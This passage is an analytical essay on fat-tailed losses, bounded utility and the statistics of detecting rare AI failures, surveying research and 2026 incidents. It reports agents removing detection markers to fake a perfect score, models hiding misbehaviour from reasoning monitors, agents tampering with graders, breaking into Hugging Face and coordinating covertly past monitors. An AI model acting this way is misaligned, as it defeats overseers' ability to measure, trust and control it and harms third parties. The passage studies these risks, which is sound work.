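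Physical limits on warming also don't guarantee a limit on the loss of utility. In a simple model that Millner examines, there is a maximum amount of warming possible by any given date. But he points out that common damage formulas leave consumption above zero even when the average temperature reaches the boiling point of blood. If consumption reaches zero at some finite temperature, and the planet has any chance of getting that hot, expected utility is minus infinity whenever γ is at least 1. The theorem then depends on an infinite loss rather than on finite losses that grow without limit, and it no longer needs a heavy tail.

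The most successful criticism concerns the utility function. The economist Robert Pindyck argued in 2011 that it makes little sense for the value of extra consumption to be unlimited, and that once this value has a limit, a fat tail can matter less than a thin one. For example, suppose harm is the square of the financial loss, and compare two risks that each cost 2 dollars on average. One loss exceeds *x* dollars with probability *e* to the power −*x*/2, and the other with probability 1/*x*² for every *x* above 1. The expected harm is 8 for the thin-tailed risk and infinite for the fat-tailed one. But if losses above 10 dollars count as 10, the expected harm is about 7.7 for the thin-tailed risk and 5.6 for the fat-tailed one, because the thin-tailed risk produces moderately large losses more often. The fat-tailed risk is worse again if the cap exceeds about 33 dollars.

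Arrow and Priebsch keep the heavy tails and propose utility functions with both a floor and a ceiling. Utility with constant relative risk aversion γ cannot have both, because it has no floor when γ is 1 or more and no ceiling when γ is 1 or less. A bounded function therefore generally needs a lower γ for the very poor than for the very rich. In the simple example *C*/(1 + *C*), γ rises from 0 to 2 as consumption increases.

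This removes the infinity, but not the need to decide how bad a catastrophe is. Under *C*/(1 + *C*), λ is only 2, compared with about 100 for a single human life in the estimates Weitzman uses. People with this utility function would give up just 0.0002 percent of their consumption to remove a one-in-a-million chance of losing everything. The function is mathematically convenient but gives far too little weight to the end of civilisation.

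Millner accepts the criticism of the utility function and shows that other functions give finite answers. But he adds that society's utility may have no lower bound even if every individual's does, because a vanishingly small fraction of extremely risk-averse people can determine the average, much as rare failures can in a population of programs. He also notes that the debate had mostly judged outcomes by average utility, although a catastrophe changes how many people there are. He prefers to add up how far each person's utility is above or below a fixed critical level, and finds that this reduces the weight of catastrophes.

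Weitzman largely kept his conclusion, writing in a symposium that he was far more committed to the basic ideas than to the particular model (Weitzman 2011). His position is reasonable because, although the replies undermine the claim that the expected loss must be infinite, the size of that loss still depends on a lower bound on utility that nobody can measure.

### Whether harm itself has a limit

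The best argument against a lower bound is that harm adds up across victims. If a faulty medical program injures one patient, that injury matters just as much whether the program has already injured ten other people or ten million. Total harm is then proportional to the number of victims, so it is limited only if the number of victims is limited.

Duration works the same way. A loss of one million dollars a year that never ends adds up to infinity if every year counts equally. Discounting the future by 1 percent a year reduces the total to about 100 million dollars. Economists disagree sharply about whether such discounting is ethical when the losses fall on later generations, so a lower bound that depends on it can be disputed for the same reason.

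One argument for a lower bound is that every real AI system has finite computing power and energy, and can affect only a finite number of beings in a finite time. If these limits are permanent, losses can't grow indefinitely, so utility has a lower bound. But that bound could be extremely low, and in the worked example, lowering it meant the expected loss took longer to become small.

Even if utility has a floor, uncertainty about where it lies can make the expected loss infinite. Suppose the largest possible loss exceeds *x* million dollars with probability 1/*x*, for every *x* above 1, and a failing program always causes the largest loss possible. Utility has a floor whatever the true limit is, but the expected loss from a failure is infinite. Finite resources therefore guarantee a finite expected loss only if uncertainty about those resources is also bounded.

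Unlimited losses also lead to strange choices. In a version of the St. Petersburg gamble with losses in place of prizes, a person who values every dollar equally will lose some finite amount, perhaps 8 dollars. If someone then offers to cancel that loss and pay her one dollar to play again, she refuses however much she has lost, because the new gamble has an infinite expected loss. Yet if she always accepted, she would face the original gamble with an extra dollar.

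In *Infinite Prospects* (2021), Jeffrey Sanford Russell and Yoaav Isaacs trace the trouble in such cases to a failure of the principle that an option is better overall if it is better in every one of an infinite list of possibilities. A theory that keeps this principle must exclude unlimited utility. They conclude that the preferences behind the St. Petersburg paradox are defective and that allowing infinite utilities does not repair them.

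Bounded utility also leads to a paradox. In *A Paradox for Tiny Probabilities and Enormous Values*, Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas consider a series of trades, each of which makes a good outcome slightly less likely but much better. The argument also works for harm. Suppose one person is certain to die, and each of 50,000 trades lowers the probability of any deaths by a tenth of a percent but multiplies the number of deaths by ten. Refusing each trade seems right, but someone with consistent preferences who refuses them all must prefer one certain death to a chance of about 2 in 10²² that 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ people die.

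People who find that conclusion unacceptable have to accept at least one of the trades, or give up the principle that someone who prefers A to B and B to C must prefer A to C. A floor on utility leads them to accept one, because once there are enough deaths to bring utility near the floor, ten times as many count as hardly any worse.

Ignoring very small probabilities would avoid extreme conclusions without requiring utility to have a lower bound, but Weitzman objects that any cut-off is arbitrary. Whether a risk falls below the cut-off also depends on how people group risks. If the cut-off is one in a million, a developer could ignore the risk from a single program with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing, but not the combined risk from a billion such programs.

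Assuming a floor can lead to worse choices because it treats all losses beneath the floor as equal. Suppose a developer sets the floor at a loss of one trillion dollars and must choose between a program with a 1 percent chance of losing one trillion dollars and another with a 0.99 percent chance of losing 1,000 trillion. With losses capped at the floor, the expected loss is 10 billion dollars for the first program and 9.9 billion for the second. The developer therefore picks the second, although its true expected loss is almost a thousand times that of the first.

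A utility function that approaches its floor gradually would still distinguish between these losses but would undervalue later victims. If the harm from *N* deaths is *N*/(*N* + 1 billion), the next death after the first nine billion counts only about a hundredth as much as the first death did.

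## Experiments and incidents involving rare harm from AI systems

A developer who can't settle by argument whether losses have a floor might hope to settle it by testing. Suppose each run of a program causes a catastrophe with probability *p*, independently of the other runs. The chance that *n* runs all go well is then (1 − *p*)ⁿ. After *n* clean runs, the developer can reject with 95 percent confidence any value of *p* that makes this chance smaller than 5 percent. The upper limit on *p* is therefore the value at which (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05. For small *p*, (1 − *p*)ⁿ is about *e*^(−*np*), and the natural logarithm of 20 is very close to 3, so the limit is about 3/*n*.

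After 1,000 clean runs, the probability of catastrophe could still be as high as 0.3 percent per run. The developer needs three million clean runs to lower that limit to one in a million.

A limit on the expected loss also requires a limit on the damage. If no run can lose more than *L* dollars, 1,000 clean runs limit the expected loss from catastrophes to 0.003 × *L* per run. That is 3,000 dollars if *L* is one million, and three billion dollars if *L* is one trillion. If the possible loss is unlimited, no number of clean runs can limit the expected loss. If the largest possible loss grows by 20 percent per generation, as in one case of the worked example, the developer needs 20 percent more clean runs each generation to keep the same limit, or about 9,100 times as many after 50 generations.

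Testing cannot show that a floor is missing either. The earlier example of a loss that exceeds *x* dollars with probability 1/*x*, for every *x* above 1, has an infinite expected value, but a sample of one million such losses typically averages around 16 dollars. With a floor that caps each loss at one trillion dollars, the expected value is about 29 dollars. The samples with and without the floor differ only if one of the million losses exceeds one trillion dollars, which has a probability of about one in a million. The same argument works for any unlimited loss and any finite sample, because we can always set the floor so low that the sample almost certainly contains nothing below it.

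If a harmless program acquires a one-in-a-billion chance per run of causing an enormous loss, there is a 99.9 percent chance that a million test runs will not reveal it.

### Estimating failures too rare to sample

Researchers can estimate how often some kinds of rare failure occur without waiting for them to turn up. If a model gives a harmful answer once in 10,000 attempts, 500 ordinary samples have a 95 percent chance of containing none. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) presents a method for estimating probabilities this small from 500 samples. The researchers alter the model's internal activations to get a similar but unsafe version that gives harmful answers more often. They sample from that version and correct for the change, so that an answer it gives 1,000 times as often as the original model counts as a thousandth of an answer.

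This technique, importance sampling, depends on the unsafe version giving harmful answers more often, so it will still miss any that both versions almost never give.

In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) estimate the probability of rare behaviour in stages. They start with randomly generated prompts, keep those that produce the most severe responses, generate new prompts near them, and repeat the process with a stricter threshold. If they keep the worst tenth each time, three stages lead to behaviour that only one in a thousand of the original prompts would produce. They calculate the probability of the rare behaviour by multiplying the probabilities from each stage, which are large enough to measure.

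Eshra and colleagues could estimate how often a model produces extremely long responses, which waste computing power, with as few as 200 evaluations. They made these estimates for ten open models and two commercial ones, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. They created the prompts by converting random points in a mathematical space into text, so they use the results to compare models, not to predict rates in real use. OpenAI has a simulation that uses realistic conversations, but Eshra and colleagues note that it loses precision when events are rare enough.

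The staged method also needs milder versions of the failure to guide its search toward the severe one. Response length has them, since a response can be slightly too long before it is far too long. A program that works perfectly until it deletes a hospital's records does not.

### Forecasting from the worst queries

Jones and colleagues instead extrapolate from the worst cases in a small test. For each query, they measure the probability that the model responds with the behaviour in question, which lets them distinguish among queries that have not yet produced it. A query that produces the behaviour once in a thousand attempts is more worrying than one that produces it once in a billion, although a single attempt at either would probably look safe.

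They found that these probabilities often rise in a regular way as the number of queries grows. Suppose the worst of 100 queries has a probability of *e*⁻¹², or about 6 in a million, and the worst of 1,000 has a probability of *e*⁻⁹, or about 1 in 8,000. The exponent has shrunk from 12 to 9, a factor of 0.75. If it shrinks by the same factor with every further tenfold increase in queries, it will be about 5.1 for 100,000 queries, and the worst of them will have a probability of about 1 in 158. In practice, the researchers fit the trend to the ten highest values in the test.

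Researchers checked the method by comparing forecasts made from 100 to 1,000 queries with the actual worst result among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. Most of the queries asked Claude models for help in making dangerous substances. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true probability 72 percent of the time. For misuse forecasts that went from 900 queries to 90,000, the figure was 86 percent. They were too low 34 percent of the time, compared with 72 percent for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores.

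The forecasts' average error was 1.7 powers of ten, or a factor of about 50. If that average covers the same forecasts as the 72 percent figure, the remaining 28 percent must have been off by a factor of about 3,000 or more on average. A developer who relies on a single forecast cannot tell whether it is among that 28 percent.

Jones and colleagues also forecast how often a model would choose a misaligned answer, such as one that increased its own power, in multiple-choice questions under different instructions. Their forecasts of the highest probability of a misaligned answer were off by 0.05 on average, and by 0.14 for questions where no instruction in the small test had made the model prefer the misaligned answer. Developers most need forecasts for these questions, because nothing in the small test would have alerted them to a problem.

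The simulated deployments were at most a thousand times the size of the test, and the researchers did not examine what happens when users start asking different kinds of questions. In a self-improving selection process, the model also changes, so a trend fitted to one program's worst queries may not hold for a successor that the program has written from scratch.

The method also predicts how often a behaviour occurs rather than how much damage it does, and damage, unlike probability, may have no upper limit. Jones and colleagues assume that the largest values in big samples follow the Gumbel pattern, one of three allowed by extreme-value theory, the statistics of maxima. Losses with a power-law tail follow a different pattern, so a developer who applied the Gumbel assumption to damage would rule out many of the heavy tails that make rare failures dangerous.

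### Agents that rewrite their own code

The Darwin Gödel Machine (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), the small working example of selection among self-modifying agents mentioned earlier, most closely resembles Harris's tree of programs. The experiment started with one coding agent built around a fixed language model. In each of 80 rounds, a program picked a parent from an archive, favouring agents with high scores and few offspring. The parent examined its own results on a programming test, then proposed and made a change to its code. The resulting agent joined the archive if it ran and could still edit code.

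The best agent's success rate rose from 20 to 50 percent on part of SWE-bench, a test in which agents fix bugs in real software, and from 14.2 to 30.7 percent on Polyglot, a test in several programming languages. Two of the best SWE-bench agent's ancestors scored worse than their own parents. When the researchers removed the archive and always built on the latest working version, the process had more trouble recovering from bad changes and produced worse final agents. The archive thus served a similar purpose to locked copies, although archived agents, unlike locked ones, can still have new kinds of offspring.

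Zhang and colleagues found no evidence of harmful or malicious behaviour in these agents. If the 80 new agents were independent trials, this result would put an upper limit of 3.7 percent on the share of harmful agents. The true limit is higher, because agents that inherit most of their code from one ancestor are far from independent.

In a separate run of 150 rounds, the researchers tried to stop the language model from falsely writing that it had run tests and that they had passed, which it sometimes did when its input grew very long. To detect this, they had the agent's code insert special markers whenever it actually used a tool. If the markers appeared in the model's ordinary text, the model was imitating tool use. Agents got up to 2 points for avoiding this fault.

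One agent scored 1.67 by partly solving the problem. Another reached the perfect score of 2 after only two modifications by removing the markers from its records. The model could still invent test results, but the detector could no longer catch it. The researchers had told the agents not to change the markers and had hidden the checking code from them. They saw this kind of cheating more often when they left the code visible.

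Here the program with the highest fitness had defeated the measurement, and further selection on that score would have produced more programs like it. This is a poor typical outcome rather than a rare catastrophe, and it did no damage. Anyone who read the short change to the code could see what had happened, but a developer who looked only at the scores would have picked the wrong program.

Punishing visible misbehaviour can also make misbehaviour harder to count. Lo and Zhao cite a 2025 experiment in which researchers penalised models for misbehaviour visible in their written reasoning. Under strong pressure, the models learned to hide the misbehaviour instead of stopping it. The upper limit of 3/*n* covers only failures that the tester can recognise, so a process that selects for concealment can produce a clean record without making the models safer.

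### Safety lost during self-improvement

The Darwin Gödel Machine experiments mainly measured performance, while *Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren et al., 2025) measured how safety changes when agents modify themselves. It tested agents that retrain their own models, store lessons from past work, write tools for later use, or reorganise their workflows.

The table gives their results for harmful coding requests. One agent collected lessons from three rounds of ordinary software repairs, without any change to its underlying model. The other went through 20 rounds of automatic workflow improvement on ordinary programming tasks. The last column shows the results after the researchers added an instruction to treat stored lessons with caution or to pay attention to safety.

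| What changed | Response to harmful requests | Before | After | With added instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stored lessons | Refused | 99.4% | 54.4% | 66.9% |
| Stored lessons | Carried out | 0.6% | 20.6% | 13.1% |
| Workflow | Refused | 36.3% | 5.6% | 13.1% |
| Workflow | Carried out | 54.4% | 83.1% | 77.5% |

The improved workflow made three separate attempts at each task and chose the most promising one. This looked harmless, but for harmful requests it could favour detailed, working malware over a crude imitation. If each attempt succeeds as often as the original agent did, always choosing the most harmful of three would raise the success rate from 54.4 percent to at most about 91 percent. The observed rate of 83.1 percent is not far below that, even though nobody had set out to select for harm.

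Shao and colleagues found that every model they tested became less safe after training on data it had generated itself. In a run of 200 training steps, with a safety test every ten, safety declined gradually. The decline occurred even when the generated data contained nothing openly harmful. Safety training afterwards raised one model's share of safe responses from 59.5 to 62.75 percent, still below its level before self-training.

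Stored experience could also change an agent abruptly. In a simulation of 100 rounds of customer service, an agent's behaviour stayed stable for 50 rounds and then collapsed by round 60. In between, after granting an unreasonable refund and receiving a high rating, it began to treat refunds as the way to please customers. The researchers checked the agent every ten rounds with ten test queries. Even if all ten answers are clean, the failure rate could be as high as 26 percent, so this check can detect a collapse but not the small increase in failures that might come before one.

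These results are good evidence that systems can become less safe while they improve at something else. But the failures were common. A fault that appears in 20 percent of responses shows up in the first few dozen tests, whereas the catastrophe in Harris's model can come from one program in a million.

The measurements also leave out severity. Each harmful request that the agent carries out counts once, whether the resulting program would disable a laptop or a power station. The same failure rate could have meant greater harm as the agents became more capable, but the experiments did not test this.

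A tool that an agent writes for one task can also cause harm in a later one. Shao and colleagues tested this with agents built on eight models. They gave each agent a harmless task that might lead it to write a tool, then a similar task in which the tool could be unsafe. On average, the agents handled 65.5 percent of the second tasks unsafely. Some of the tools were faulty from the start, while others were sound but the agent used them without a necessary check. Testing each tool only when the agent wrote it would have missed the second kind of failure.

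### What successors inherit

In the selection model, a flaw lasts if the programs that inherit it keep their high fitness. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (Pu, Gao et al., 2026) describes an experiment in which Roesner and Kohno produced such a flaw on purpose. They used Hyperagents, a system in which one agent rewrites both a second agent and its own method of making improvements. They contaminated the test tasks so that skipping a standard website security check helped solve them. The first agent then added a permanent instruction to skip the check. Later versions inherited the instruction and wrote insecure code for unrelated, harmless tasks, even after further rounds of improvement on a clean test.

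The clean test didn't remove the flaw, presumably because insecure code could still earn a good score. In Harris's model, harm persists among the fittest programs for the same reason.

Other evidence is less direct. Gong, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI*, point out that many studies of escapes, sabotage and unsafe tool use do not necessarily show risk accumulating under self-improvement. A failure in one version may not recur in the next. If two descendants fail in the same way, they may have inherited the fault or acquired it separately. A failure first discovered in the tenth version may have been present in the first. To show accumulation, researchers must test successive versions in the same way and judge them by the same standard.

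Comparing the failure rates of two versions takes many runs when failures are rare. Suppose the old version fails once in every 10,000 runs and the new one fails twice. A developer needs about 235,000 runs of each version to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the increase at the usual 5 percent significance level. Finding out whether the failure rate will keep rising over 50 generations would take many times more runs.

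Existing experiments on repeated improvement are also short. Pu and colleagues list one with 15 self-edits, one with 20 or 40 rounds of experience, one with two training cycles, and one with 100 search rounds. They warn that these units are not comparable. Rounds also differ from generations, since the Darwin Gödel Machine's cheating agent came from a 150-round run but was only two modifications away from the original. In the worked example with a floor of one trillion dollars, expected losses rose for 76 generations before they began to fall, so experiments this short could easily end before the direction of the trend became clear.

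Developers could compensate with better tests of each change. Pu and colleagues describe a method that automatically searches for small sets of tests that detect changes in a program's behaviour. For one coding agent, these tests rejected 59.9 percent of the revisions that changed its behaviour, compared with 25.3 percent for the tests that came with the software. They wrongly rejected 4 percent of revisions that left behaviour unchanged. Not every change in behaviour is dangerous, but missing about two in five is far from the shrinking error rates that Scrivens's conditions require.

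Rare failures may be the first ones developers stop finding. According to theoretical work that Pu and colleagues cite, when each model learns mainly from data that earlier models generated, the least frequent patterns disappear first. A developer who searches this data for weaknesses will then find fewer and fewer examples of unusual situations that the deployed system may still encounter.

### Two incidents in 2026

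Unplanned failures are a different kind of evidence because nobody designed them to demonstrate a theory. In 2026, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates AI models, recorded unsanctioned actions on the live internet in 10 of 122 test runs (8.2 percent). If the runs were independent, the underlying rate was probably between 4 and 15 percent. Ordinary tests can detect a rate this high, but it applies to the conditions of those runs, not to everyday use.

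The larger incident happened in July, during an evaluation of about 1,200 AI agents at OpenAI. Lo and Zhao write that much of the agents' activity went into understanding, fooling or tampering with the system that graded them. About 700 of them took part in breaking into the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

About 700 agents would have joined if each had independently had a 58 percent chance of joining, so the number alone is not proof that they influenced each other. But then every similar evaluation would produce hundreds of intruders. Suppose that 99 other evaluations of the same size had produced none. The average rate would be 700 in 120,000, or about 0.6 percent. At that rate, independent agents would produce around seven intruders per evaluation, and a single evaluation with 700 would be practically impossible. If agents fail together, we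 would expect long stretches without trouble followed by hundreds of failures at once.

METR investigated the incident and found that the agents, which were supposed to be isolated, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned board. Such communication can make one agent's discovery available to all of them. Agents that don't communicate can still fail together if they share model weights or infrastructure, as in Lo and Zhao's model.

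Monitoring messages may not be enough to restore independence. Gong and colleagues cite an experiment in which repeated feedback on their tasks led agents to develop hidden ways of communicating, without any change to their underlying models. The agents leaked confidential information despite explicit restrictions and a monitor that checked their messages.

Shared failures weaken the evidence from clean tests. If the outcomes of any two agents have a correlation of ρ, then *n* agents give about as precise an estimate of the failure rate as

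*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With 1,200 agents and a correlation of only 0.1, this is about 10. If all the agents always behave alike, a clean evaluation amounts to a single clean trial. The 95 percent upper limit on the probability of failure is then 95 percent, compared with 0.25 percent for 1,200 independent trials.

More agents therefore don't always make a better test. To learn about failures that affect all copies at once, a developer has to repeat the whole evaluation under different conditions, and each repetition may count for little more than one observation. Incident counts need similar care because, as Gong and colleagues note, a rise in harmful incidents may reflect more opportunities for failure rather than a higher failure rate.

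Neither incident involved agents designing successors that then competed for computing power over many generations, so the incidents give no estimate of how quickly failures become rarer or more harmful from one generation to the next. The reported harms were also finite, so neither case is an example of the infinite loss in Harris's illustration, though this is not evidence that utility has a lower bound.

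The July intrusion supports the selection model's assumption that a program can do harm before selection removes it. OpenAI was still evaluating the agents when they broke into another company's systems.
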